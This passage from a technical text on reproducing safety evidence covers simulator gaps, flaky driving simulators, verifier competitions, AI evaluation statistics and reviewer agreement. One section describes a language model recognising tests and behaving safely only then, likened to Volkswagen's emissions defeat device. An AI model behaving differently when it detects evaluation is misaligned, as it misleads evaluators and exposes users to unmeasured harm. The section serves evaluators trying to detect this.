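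The trials produced 90 passes and no failures on the requirement for hand speed within 10 centimetres of a person. The 500 simulator runs did not test this requirement, because the hand never came that close. Agreement on the success rate did not show that the simulator was adequate for these other claims.

### Agreement without tuning

Later studies compare simulated and real behaviour without first fitting one to the other so closely. In *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied five robots that fetch items in a cloakroom and must never enter a red zone in front of the fire exit. Robots entered the zone in a simple simulator, in a more detailed one and in physical trials. A formal model gave the same result, but it used data from the simulators, so it added little independent support.

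The agreement hardly matters for this claim, since one real robot in front of the fire exit refutes "never". But in 200-second trials, a robot was in the red zone for an average of 73 seconds in reality and only 46 in the detailed simulation. If the rule had allowed an average of 60 seconds, the simulated swarm would have passed and the real one would have failed. There were only five physical trials and ten detailed simulations, so some of the gap may be chance.

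To find the source of a gap, engineers can replace the simulated parts step by step. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, did this with a small car on indoor tracks. They compared four set-ups:

- everything simulated;
- a real car that moves through the room but receives simulated sensor data;
- a real car whose real sensor data include added virtual objects;
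- a real car with real sensor data and real obstacles.

The full simulation underestimated how much the car's behaviour varies, and some failures appeared in one set-up but not in another. Errors in simulated sensing affected behaviour more than errors in simulated movement, and the third set-up came closest to real driving. A team with these results would know to improve the simulated camera before the simulated steering. The ranking might differ for a full-size car on a wet road, where grip matters more.

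Some claims hold up despite a gap between simulation and reality. *ROVER* (2025) used checks in simulation to improve the policy that steers a small wheeled robot, then ran the old and new policies on a real robot in a scaled-down course. The real robot turned more often than the simulated one, but the new policy still took a smoother path than the old one. This supports the claim that the new policy is better, though not claims about how close the robot passes to an obstacle. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) interviewed practitioners at several companies, who likewise judged a simulator's fidelity by its purpose.

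### Two lines of support and their shared errors

Two lines of support for a claim might each have a doubt of 0.05, meaning a 5 per cent chance of failing to establish it. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail (the joint doubt) is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025. If the same error would defeat both, the joint doubt is 0.05 and the second line adds nothing. If nothing is known about how they depend on each other, 0.05 is the only safe figure.

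Even a small chance of a shared error removes much of the benefit of having two lines. If there is a 1 per cent chance of a mistake that defeats both, and the remaining doubts about each are independent, the joint doubt is about 0.0116, more than four times the figure for full independence.

Bloomfield and Rushby handle this by making the independence of the two methods a side claim. In their example, testing gives 95 per cent confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and automatic analysis of the code gives 90 per cent. Together, the methods give 99.5 per cent confidence if they are independent. When confidence in their independence is only 90 per cent, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 99.5 per cent by 90 per cent and get 89.5 per cent.

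That is less than the tests gave alone, which can't be right if only independence is in doubt. If the two lines of evidence depend on each other, the tests still support the claim at 95 per cent. Weighting the two possibilities gives at least 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 99 per cent. The multiplication is suitable only if a false side claim would leave the program's developers with no support for the main claim.

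### When more evidence lowers confidence

A multi-legged argument supports one claim with several lines of reasoning, or legs. In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) analysed a two-legged argument that a safety system fails on fewer than one in 1,000 demands. One leg is a long series of tests without a failure, which relies on the test oracle being correct. The other is a successful verification of the system against its specification, which relies on the specification being correct.

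These two doubts are linked because engineers usually derive the oracle from the specification. Littlewood and Wright represent the links in a Bayesian belief network. They pessimistically assume that any system passes every test if the oracle is wrong, and passes verification if the specification is wrong. The table shows the remaining doubt in three of their examples, next to the product of the doubts from the separate legs.

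| Example | Verification alone | Testing alone | Both legs | Product of the two doubts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally strong legs | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.045 | 0.014 |
| Somewhat stronger testing | 0.12 | 0.074 | 0.062 | 0.009 |
| Much stronger testing | 0.034 | 0.0004 | 0.033 | 0.00001 |

In the first example, the second leg removes almost two thirds of the doubt. This is a real gain, but much smaller than it would be if the two legs were independent. In the second example, the second leg removes only about a sixth of the doubt that remained after testing.

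The combined doubt can depend greatly on how much the legs share. In another example, the assessor has a 20 per cent doubt about the specification. The combined doubt is 0.00022 if the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, because the tests can then catch what the verification misses. It is 0.098, more than 400 times as high, if the oracle is always wrong in those cases, because a bad system can then pass both checks.

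In the last row of the table, the assessor is 99.96 per cent confident in the claim after 10,006 tests without a failure. Strangely, that confidence falls to 96.7 per cent after the system also passes verification.

This follows because the assessor initially believed that a system built to a correct specification had less than a 1 per cent chance of being fault-free, and that verification against a correct specification would almost never pass a faulty system. A pass was therefore unlikely if the specification was correct, but certain if it was wrong. Littlewood and Wright's figures imply that, after the tests, a pass was about 92 times as likely with a wrong specification as with a correct one.

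The pass raises the assessor's doubt about the specification from 0.04 to 3.7 per cent. In this example, a wrong specification nearly always comes with a wrong oracle, so the 10,006 tests also lose much of their value. Similarly, a teacher might start to suspect the answer key when a weak class gets full marks on a very hard exam.

The result depends more on the assessor's low opinion of the system and strong trust in the verifier than on the pessimistic assumption that every system passes verification against a wrong specification. If only half passed, whatever their quality, the doubt would still rise from 0.0004 to about 0.017. Littlewood and Wright say that some of the beliefs in this example seem unrealistic, and they take no position on whether real experts would ever face such a case. They also searched for the reverse, in which successful tests lower the confidence that verification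 has already raised, and found no example.

The example shows that a favourable result need not increase confidence. Before adding a verification result to a test record, an assessor should ask how likely the system would have been to pass if the specification were wrong.

### Choosing methods that can disagree

How checks are planned can affect how many errors they share. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) describes a robotic arm that has to grasp spent rocket stages in orbit. The engineers wrote its requirements in FRET, a tool that turns structured English into formal logic. They used those requirements as the basis for both a computer-checked proof of the grasping algorithm and a set of monitors, which they ran in simulation and on a physical test bed.

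A common source of this kind could have prevented the confusion over "ready" in the handover study. But a mistake in the shared requirement would carry into the proof and both sets of tests, and all three may then agree on the wrong result. One compromise is to share the formal requirements but have someone who has not seen them judge a sample of the physical trials against the original text. Engineers can also build their models separately. Webster and colleagues mention an autonomous navigation project in which a team did this with its simulator and formal model to gain confidence in the results.

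The extra modelling takes work, though less demanding methods can reduce the need for more demanding ones. The handover team, for example, found the grip problem before the volunteers arrived. But few developers seem to use the full combination. In *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), 34 respondents answered a survey question about checking autonomous functions. Simulation-based testing was the most common method at 20 per cent, and automated analysis of models was the least common at 3 per cent.

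Most teams can compare only simulation and physical tests. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a review of software testing in robotics, describes a common practice of using simulation during development and real-world tests for validation. If the simulated and physical tests cover different situations, their results can't contradict each other. To compare the two methods, the team has to run at least some of the same situations both ways and record the number of failures and the cause of each.

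## Repeating a test with another run, simulator or tool

Comparing a simulator with a physical test makes sense only if each gives a consistent verdict when rerun, and driving simulators often don't. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) shows a simulated car that avoids a cyclist on one run and hits the cyclist on another, with the car, cyclist and road unchanged.

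### The same simulation, ten times

Programmers call a test flaky if it passes on some runs and fails on others while the software stays the same. Amini and colleagues call this hard flakiness. They also define soft flakiness, in which the measured result varies, whether or not the verdict does. Suppose a car must stay at least 0.5 metres from a cyclist. If its closest approach is 1.4 metres on one run and 2.1 metres on the next, the test is soft flaky. If the distances are 0.3 and 0.9 metres, the test is also hard flaky.

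The team combined two simulators, CARLA and BeamNG, with several driving systems. They generated 1,000 random tests for each of four set-ups and 100 for the slowest, and ran every test ten times. Where the simulators allowed it, they fixed the random seeds, which determine a program's "random" choices, and made the simulator wait for the driving software at each step. The table shows how many tests still changed verdict between runs. The ranges cover four requirements: staying in lane, keeping away from other vehicles, keeping away from fixed objects, and reaching the destination.

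| Simulator and driving system | Tests whose verdict changed |
|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in driver | 4–16% |
| CARLA, Pylot (several networks and a conventional controller) | 0–6% |
| CARLA, Transfuser (one network does everything) | 0–40% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver | 22–74% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver on an empty single-lane road (lane-keeping only) | 1% |

The last two rows use the same simulator and the same driver, so the busier scene probably accounts for most of the difference. Amini and colleagues suggest that Pylot did better than Transfuser because its conventional controller can correct small errors in its networks' outputs.

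Fixing the seeds doesn't remove every source of variation. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists others, including the order in which messages arrive in robot software, the physics simulation, and a neural network's response time. Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn also studied the problem in CARLA, in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (2025). According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), their study found about a third of the scenarios potentially flaky, with simulator bugs and the rendering engine among the causes.

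Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 flaky tests and found physically impossible events in only one, in which the streets vanished and the car was no longer on the ground. In the others, the car behaved erratically or the runs differed in small, believable ways. Those tests may point to real weaknesses in the driving system, so discarding them could remove situations in which a slight delay determines whether the car hits somebody.

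Single runs can miss many such situations. With Pylot, single runs revealed 19 tests in which the car came too close to another vehicle, while taking the worst result from ten runs of each test revealed 66. Even ten runs can miss a problem, since a test that fails one run in ten on average has a 35 per cent chance of passing all ten.

Forcing the simulator to behave identically every time would make the test log reproducible and help engineers find a bug, but it would show only one of many ways the encounter could go. For a safety claim, recording that the car hit the cyclist on three runs out of ten is more useful than recording "pass" or "fail". The extra runs take time, which Amini and colleagues reduced by training classifiers to predict which tests need repeating. With Pylot, this took 3,631 simulations, compared with 7,391 for a simpler rule, and the two approaches found similarly dangerous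 tests.

### The same scenario in another simulator

In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) moved tests between two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They tested PeVi, a system that warns drivers about pedestrians. The scene was deliberately simple, with one car on a straight road and one pedestrian crossing from the right. A search algorithm varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed to find dangerous encounters. The team counted a safety violation when the car hit or nearly hit the pedestrian and PeVi failed to detect them.

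The search produced 400 dangerous encounters in each simulator, of which 229 were violations in PreScan and 236 in Pro-SiVIC. Despite these similar totals, only 78 of PreScan's 229 violations recurred when the team ran the same encounters in Pro-SiVIC. In the other direction, 212 of Pro-SiVIC's 236 violations recurred in PreScan. In 106 of the 151 cases that did not recur in Pro-SiVIC, the car and the pedestrian no longer came close to each other. In the other 45, PeVi detected the pedestrian.

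If safe verdicts are counted as well as violations, the simulators agreed on 53 per cent of the encounters found in PreScan and 94 per cent of those found in Pro-SiVIC. Unrelated verdicts on the PreScan encounters would still have agreed about 47 per cent of the time, given how many violations each simulator produced. A rate of agreement means little without knowing how the tests were chosen, because a search in one simulator can easily pick encounters that depend on that simulator's peculiarities.

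The pedestrians' clothes and running styles differed between the simulators, and mountains hid the horizon in Pro-SiVIC. About a fifth of Pro-SiVIC's messages failed to reach PeVi, so Borg and colleagues ran each Pro-SiVIC scenario 20 times and used the most common result.

In both simulators, every generated encounter in which the car travelled at 72 kilometres per hour or more was a violation. This would be a reasonable basis for investigating PeVi's performance at high speed, even though many individual encounters had different verdicts in the two simulators. However, the car's speed best explained the violations in PreScan, while the pedestrian's direction and speed best explained them in Pro-SiVIC.

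Agreement can also look better than it is because most tests are easy. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) ran 592 scenarios in both a simple, fast simulator and a detailed, slow one. The verdicts matched in 78.5 per cent of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3 per cent for another. But both simulators recorded a failure in only 1.7 per cent of all scenarios, so nearly all the matching verdicts were passes.

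SimFusion uses these results to save time. It predicts whether the two simulators will agree, runs the scenario in the fast one if so, and otherwise uses the detailed one. On average it found 2.1 times as many failures as a search that used only the detailed simulator. But when Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of tests that had passed in the fast simulator and reran them in the detailed one, 20 per cent failed in an emergency-braking scenario and 16 per cent in a motorway scenario. Those missed failures may be acceptable to a team looking for failures, but they would make passes in the fast simulator a poor basis for claiming that the scenarios are safe.

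### Searching for failures that simulators share

MultiSim uses disagreement during the search itself. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, designed it to find roads on which a lane-keeping system fails in more than one simulator. It works as follows:

1. Generate 20 random roads, each described by the angles and lengths of its segments.
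2. Drive every road in two simulators and measure how far the car strays from the centre of its lane.
3. Favour roads on which the car strays far in both simulators, the two distances are similar, and the layout differs from earlier roads.
4. Make new roads by swapping the ends of good ones or changing a segment, and replace some weak roads with random ones.
5. Repeat until the time runs out, then keep the roads on which the car strayed more than 2.2 metres in both simulators.

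The team tried this with three driving systems and three simulators: BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey. They then reran a sample of the failures five times in each simulator that the search had not used. They called a failure valid if it occurred on every rerun.

About 70 per cent of the failures MultiSim found were valid, compared with 65 per cent for an earlier method that searches separately in two simulators and then exchanges the tests, and 47 per cent for searches in a single simulator.

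MultiSim's lead over single simulators may come partly from how failures were checked. A failure found by a single-simulator search had to recur on ten reruns, five in each of the two simulators the search had not used, while a MultiSim failure had to recur on only five. A failure that occurs on 95 per cent of runs in every simulator has a 77 per cent chance of recurring on all five reruns and a 60 per cent chance of recurring on all ten.

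Results also varied widely around the average. When MultiSim used BeamNG and Donkey, 99 per cent of failures were valid for one driving system but only about 26 per cent for another. A pair of simulators that works well for one system may therefore work badly for another, and engineers can find out only by checking the results against another source.

None of these percentages measures how often the failures would happen on a road, because nobody drove a real car. A failure in all three simulators deserves some weight because one simplified model of the car is unlikely to explain it: BeamNG calculates how a car's body bends, while Udacity and Donkey treat it as rigid. But the team had trained the driving systems on images from these simulators, and all three showed an asphalt road through green grass in sunny weather, so a weakness that appears only in rain or low sun would not show up in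 any of them.

The search also sets aside roads on which the simulators disagree, and some of the failures on those roads may be real. SimFusion's detailed simulators often exposed failures that the simple ones missed. A developer with a long list of failures can sensibly start with those that occur in every simulator, but someone who has to justify a claim that the car is safe also needs to explain the others or try them on a test track.

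### When verification tools contradict each other

A neural-network verifier takes a trained network and a precise property, such as "no change of up to 2 per cent in the brightness of any pixel makes the detector miss the person in this image". It tries to prove that the property holds for every allowed input or to find a counterexample, an input that violates it. If it runs out of time, it gives no answer.

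VNN-COMP, an annual competition, runs such tools on the same problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, reports many cases in which the tools' results differed without contradicting each other. For example, on 60 difficult image-recognition problems, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 38 and PyRAT, which came third, settled 16. On 186 problems from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, these two tools and the runner-up all found that 139 properties held and 47 did not.

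The organisers also recorded at least one incorrect result for eight of the 13 tools. An unfinished tool called Agate had 955, NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58 and α,β-CROWN had one. These counts include violations reported without a valid counterexample, so they do not show how many false proofs there were. In the collision-avoidance problems, for example, Agate incurred 46 penalties, almost the same as the number of properties that were actually violated. It may have detected many of these violations without producing counterexamples that the organisers could accept.

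A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for an incorrect one. NeuralSAT still came fourth despite its penalties, because penalties cannot reduce the score for any group of problems below zero. A high place in the competition therefore does not guarantee that a tool's next proof is correct. The corresponding table in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists 403 incorrect results or missing counterexamples, all from one tool, Marabou.

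When tools disagree about whether a property holds, the tool that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it. One valid counterexample outweighs any number of tools that report that the property holds. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) records a property that α,β-CROWN had correctly reported as violated, but the organisers penalised the tool because its developers produced the counterexample only after the competition.

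This procedure catches a false proof only if somebody finds a counterexample. Without one, the true answer is generally unknown, as *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) explains. If every tool makes the same mistake, their results agree, and comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

Researchers have therefore built problems with known answers. For SoundnessBench, the developers of α,β-CROWN hid counterexamples where the usual search methods are unlikely to find them. If a verifier reports that a property holds for a problem with a hidden counterexample, it must be wrong, even if every other verifier reports the same result. The SAT ReLU benchmark turns 100 logic puzzles into neural networks, and 50 of the puzzles are known to have a solution while the other 50 are known to have none. Ladner and colleagues plan to explore using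 known answers to judge the tools in future competitions.

Rounding causes subtler problems, because mathematical proofs usually assume exact numbers but computers round them. Suppose an output of 1 or more would violate a property. One tool finds an input for which it calculates 1.00001, but the organisers' software calculates 0.99999. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance, so the organisers could in principle have accepted both "violated" and "holds" as correct. Under the 2026 rules, the tool that found the input still gets its points, because the difference is below 0.0001, but the organisers cannot use that input to penalise a tool that reported "holds".

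### What a proof certificate adds

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, but if a tool reports only that a property "holds", an assessor has nothing to check. A proof certificate records the proof so that a separate, much simpler program can verify it.

For example, a small network takes a number x between −1 and 1 and adds two parts. One equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and the other equals −x when x is negative and 0 otherwise. The property to prove is that the sum never exceeds 1.5. Each part can reach 1, so adding their maximums gives an upper limit of 2, which is too high to prove the property. The verifier therefore splits the range at zero. In each half, one part is always 0 and the other is at most 1, so the sum is at most 1 and the property holds.

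The certificate lists the two ranges and the limit for each. The checker confirms that the ranges cover every allowed input and that both limits are correct. It doesn't need the code that chooses where to split, which makes up much of the complicated code in a real verifier. If a bug makes the verifier skip the negative numbers, the check fails because the ranges leave a gap.

In an assurance case, one checked certificate is stronger evidence than agreement among several tools, because the argument no longer depends on those tools being free of bugs. The checker must still be correct and handle rounding. As with any proof, other evidence must show that the proven property is the right one. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs for "holds" verdicts as a longer-term goal for the competition.

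### How much an AI test score can move

To evaluate a general-purpose AI model, a laboratory typically asks it several hundred questions and reports the percentage of acceptable answers. A second laboratory may get a different percentage from the same model, for reasons including chance, prompt wording and scoring method. These evaluations seldom produce a conclusive counterexample or certificate.

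Suppose a model answers 400 of 500 questions correctly, a score of 80 per cent. If the questions are a random sample from a much larger set, the standard error, which measures the typical error due to chance, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018

or 1.8 percentage points. A rough 95 per cent range for the score on the larger set is 76.5 to 83.5 per cent. If another laboratory draws its own 500 questions, the two scores can easily differ by 4 points with nothing wrong in either laboratory.

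Asking a language model the same 500 questions again measures only how much its score varies between runs. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may answer a question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. If a model always gets 350 questions right, always gets 50 wrong, and has an even chance on the remaining 100, its score will typically vary by about 1 percentage point between runs. Averaging ten runs reduces that variation to 0.3 points, but the standard error in estimating the model's score on the larger set the questions were drawn from falls only from 1.8 to 1.5 points. Asking 1,000 different questions once would reduce it to 1.3 points and require a fifth as many answers.

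In a February 2026 report on statistical models for AI evaluation, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. An evaluator has to say which one the reported uncertainty describes.

The simple formula also assumes that the questions are independent. If they come in 100 groups of five, each about the same document, one misread document may lead to five wrong answers. With a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the standard error rises from 1.8 to 3.1 points. The formula is also unreliable when the measured rate is near 0 or 100 per cent. If a model refuses all 500 dangerous requests in a test, the formula gives a standard error of zero, but the true failure rate could be as high as 0.6 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

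More runs do not remove an error that every run shares. One laboratory may ask the model to answer with a single letter, while another lets it reason first. If their scores are 74 and 83 per cent, repeating each test many times will only measure that gap more precisely. Scoring can cause the same problem. If an automatic scorer rejects 5 per cent of correct answers and accepts 10 per cent of wrong ones, a model that is right 80 per cent of the time will score 78 per cent on average. Two laboratories using the same scorer will therefore agree on the wrong figure.

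Government bodies have started to look for such differences together. In 2025, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes reported on a joint exercise, led by Singapore, in which they tested two models in ten languages with more than 6,000 translated prompts. People and a language model judged the answers. The strength of the tested models' safeguards varied by language, as did the reliability of the language model's judgments. Faulty scoring could therefore make a model look safer in one language than in another.

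A later exercise the same year tested AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. The members focused more on how to run such tests than on what the models could do. This was sensible because an agent's result can depend on how many steps it is allowed, which tools it has and how many times it can retry, as well as on the model.

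In January 2026 NIST published draft guidance on automated benchmark tests of language models. It covers choosing a test that fits the purpose, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. For a second team to repeat a test, the first has to record at least the exact model version, the prompts, the sampling settings, the limits on tools and time, and the scoring rules. Other teams can then change one of these at a time to find out why two scores differ.

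### Tests that a system can recognise

All these calculations assume that the system behaves in a test as it does in use. The software in Volkswagen's diesel cars broke this assumption by detecting the official laboratory test and switching the pollution controls fully on only then. Another laboratory could repeat the test with the same equipment and get the same clean result, but measurements on the road showed higher emissions.

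A language model may also detect signs that it is being tested, such as an artificial scenario, a familiar benchmark question or an obviously fake email address. Training may have taught it to answer more carefully when a request looks like a test, so its behavior can change even without any intention to deceive.

Suppose a model does something harmful in 2 per cent of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99 per cent of tests. An evaluator should expect about two harmful actions in 10,000 tests, while users should expect 200 in 10,000 real tasks. If the model recognises every test, the evaluator will see no harmful actions, however many tests they run. The usual formula would then give a very small upper limit on the failure rate, but that limit would apply only to tests.

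A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, and repeating the test at a second laboratory won't reveal this if both tests contain the same clues. Evaluators can instead change the clues and keep the task the same, for example by replacing invented names and files with realistic ones. If the model's behaviour changes, the original score doesn't predict how it will behave in ordinary use. If its behaviour stays the same, the model may be consistent, or it may have recognised both versions as tests. To find out which, evaluators need evidence from real use, such as a monitored trial in which a person approves every action that could do harm.

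## Whether different assessors reach the same verdict

Suppose an AI agent carries out 10,000 tasks in a monitored trial, and its human supervisor blocks two harmful actions. One inspector approves the agent because the supervision worked both times, while another rejects it because two attempts are too many. Both have read the log correctly, and more tests would not necessarily resolve their disagreement.

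### Where judgement enters

Software can check the form of an assurance case, but people have to judge its content. An inspector of the warehouse robot must decide whether each piece of evidence is relevant. Brake tests on the manufacturer's floor count only if the warehouse floor grips the wheels equally well. The inspector must also decide whether there is enough evidence. A log of 10,000 approaches may satisfy one inspector, while another asks how many involved somebody crouching.

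Missing hazards are harder to judge because they don't appear in the case. An inspector who once worked in a cold store may think of ice on the floor, which a software specialist may overlook. Finally, someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. More facts can often settle the other questions, but this one also depends on how much risk people think warehouse staff should bear for faster deliveries.

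*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) summarises discussions with people from industry, accident insurers and standards bodies in ExamAI, a German project on testing and auditing AI. According to the paper, different auditors would ideally always reach the same result, but they lack objective criteria for accepting an assurance case. A fixed review process doesn't solve this, because it specifies how to assess a case but not when to accept it. These discussions show what experts think is missing, but not how often auditors disagree.

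Conventional safety standards leave less to the auditor's judgment. They assign each safety function a level according to its risk and provide tables of measures that developers can choose from at that level. Adler and Klaes explain that the tables don't cover machine learning. Adding the usual failure targets wouldn't work either, because a function at the strictest level may fail at most once in 10,000 demands, and Adler and Klaes put the error rate of common trained classifiers at between one in 10 and one in 1,000.

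### Measuring agreement

Suppose two inspectors review the same 100 assurance cases and each rejects five, but only one case is rejected by both. They agree on 92 per cent of verdicts, even though each accepted four of the five cases the other rejected. If they had picked their five rejections at random, they would still have agreed on 90.5 per cent of verdicts on average.

Cohen's kappa, a measure named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. With p for the observed agreement and q for the agreement expected by chance, it is

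κ = (p − q) / (1 − q)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The two inspectors score (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16.

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) reports kappa for a real exercise. In its framework, an assessor scores each of a project's security controls, such as vulnerability scanning, from 0 (missing) to 3 (strong). Software then uses the scores to rate how feasible various attacks are. Two assessors, A and B, separately scored 15 controls in each of two open-source AI projects. The table counts their 30 pairs of scores.

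| | B gives 0 | B gives 1 | B gives 2 | B gives 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gives 0 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 13 |
| A gives 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| A gives 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| A gives 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 30 |

The scores match in 9 + 2 + 6 + 1 = 18 pairs, or 60 per cent. To find the agreement expected by chance, multiply A's and B's totals for each score, add the products and divide by 30 squared:

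(13 × 12 + 7 × 7 + 9 × 9 + 1 × 2) / 900 = 0.32

Kappa is therefore 0.28 / 0.68, or 0.41. This version counts a difference of one level the same as a difference of three. Weighted kappa penalizes small differences less than large ones, and all but one of the 30 pairs were within one level. Weighted kappa is 0.58 if the penalty is proportional to the difference, and 0.73 if it is proportional to the square of the difference.

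Huang and colleagues call this moderate to substantial agreement and expect such small differences to have little effect on the attack ratings, but that is doubtful for some of the differences. Under their rules, an attack gets the highest feasibility rating if a mandatory control for one of the core defences scores 0. In seven of the 12 disagreements, one assessor gave 0 and the other a higher score. In the weighted figures, most of these count as small disagreements, although the difference between 0 and 1 can affect the rating more than any other.

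In half of the matching pairs, both scores were zero, which meant the control had no visible evidence in the listed files. Only nine of the other 21 pairs matched. With so few pairs, the unweighted kappa of 0.41 is compatible with true values from about 0.15 to 0.67. The exercise also tested only a scoring rubric. The assessors knew which files to look at, and they didn't have to find missing hazards or decide whether a system was safe enough, as they would when reviewing a whole safety case.

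### Seven analyses of one ammonia plant

Assessors can also disagree about the risk estimates on which a safety case relies. In the European project ASSURANCE (1998 to 2001), seven teams from organisations such as Britain's Health and Safety Executive and the University of Bologna separately analysed the risk of the same ammonia storage plant. All had access to the same information. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compares their results.

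Six teams estimated how often each accident in the same set would happen. The table gives the lowest and highest estimates for four of these accidents, converted from yearly frequencies.

| Accident | Highest estimate | Lowest estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 4-inch pipe breaks | once in 1,400 years | once in 17,000 years | 12 |
| A pressurised tank ruptures | once in 77,000 years | once in 2 million years | 26 |
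| The arm that unloads ships breaks or disconnects | once in 170 years | once in 240,000 years | 1,400 |
| The arm that unloads trucks breaks or disconnects | once in 270 years | once in 6.7 million years | 25,000 |

If a regulator had limited the truck accident to once in 100,000 years, three of the six estimates would have met the limit and three would have exceeded it.

Much of the spread came from assumptions about the plant. For a leak from the ammonia feed pipe, one team counted 10 metres of pipe and another counted 1,000. For a different pipe, one team assumed 20 hours of use a year while others assumed continuous use. The teams also used different failure-rate databases, and sometimes took different numbers from the same source.

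The teams agreed much better on the order of the risks. All six ranked the rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely accidents, and they nearly agreed on the most likely ones. The seventh team used another method, counting how many independent failures would have to coincide. It ranked the truck's tank among the most likely accidents. It ranked the ship's unloading arm among the least likely, though four of the other teams had ranked it among the most likely. Lauridsen and colleagues object that counting barriers isn't enough without also judging how good each one is.

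Teams with similar methods may therefore agree on which danger to tackle first, even if they disagree on whether the plant meets a numerical limit. There is little reason to expect estimates for a new kind of robot to agree more closely, because it lacks decades of failure records.

### What reviewers do in practice

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) reports interviews with 19 people who had worked on assurance cases for real systems. The interviewees had an average of 16 years' experience in assurance, in industries such as cars, defence and aviation. All 19 relied on peer or independent review. Twelve had used defeaters, nine had used checklists, and only two had calculated confidence for a real system.

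"Review" can mean different things. Five of the interviewees described checking the argument step by step to see whether the subclaims support the claim above them. They usually contrasted this with reviews that look for spelling mistakes or check notation. Two signatures on a safety case therefore mean little unless the reviewers also record what they checked.

One interviewee was uncomfortable with how much trust people put in peer review. Another described a company that had already written safety cases for several releases of its product. When its engineers first searched systematically for defeaters, they found about 25 problems they hadn't seen before, about 12 of them hard to fix.

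In interviews by Diemert and colleagues, nine of the 19 participants named subjectivity as a barrier to assessing confidence. One asked whom to trust if two people put totally different numbers on the same argument. The researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks, so the counts may not be typical of the field, and interviews can't measure how often reviewers disagree.

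In their own analysis, two analysts separately labelled each interview passage by topic and agreed, on average, on 57 per cent of the detailed labels. After they met to discuss the differences, they agreed on 97 per cent. Discussion can correct an oversight, but it can also let one person persuade the other. An organisation that wants to know how far its reviewers agree should record their verdicts before they discuss them.

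### When the reviewers agree and are wrong

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017) explains in *Zen and Safety Cases* that the crew could not reach the part of the fuselage where the fire started, which had no automatic fire suppression.

The Nimrod had a recent safety case. BAE Systems wrote the first two phases between 2001 and 2005, a Ministry of Defence project team completed the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, led the official inquiry and published its findings as *The Nimrod Review*. The review's executive summary, reposted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concludes that a careful one would have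 identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

BAE Systems had left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", and nobody had properly assessed the one that destroyed the aircraft. Army Technology reports that the project team's leader said in evidence that such an explosion had been graded "improbable". A higher grade would have led to further action.

According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, the inquiry compared the work to archaeology because people searched old documents for proof that the aircraft was safe rather than looking for gaps in its safety. The ministry and QinetiQ failed to ask intelligent questions about the result.

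The danger of that particular pipe may have been less obvious in 2004 than it was to the inquiry after the crash, but asking why so many hazards were still open required neither hindsight nor much knowledge of fuel systems. The three organisations were also not independent in the sense that matters for reproducibility, because they worked from the same documents and towards the same expected answer.

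Approvals can be measured as evidence in the same way as tests. If a casual reviewer approves 90 per cent of sound cases and 80 per cent of bad ones, each approval multiplies the odds that a case is sound by 0.9 / 0.8, or 1.125. Three such approvals multiply the odds by about 1.4, even if the reviewers are independent. One approval from a careful reviewer, who approves 90 per cent of sound cases but only 20 per cent of bad ones, multiplies the odds by 4.5.

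### Clearer criteria and outside assessors

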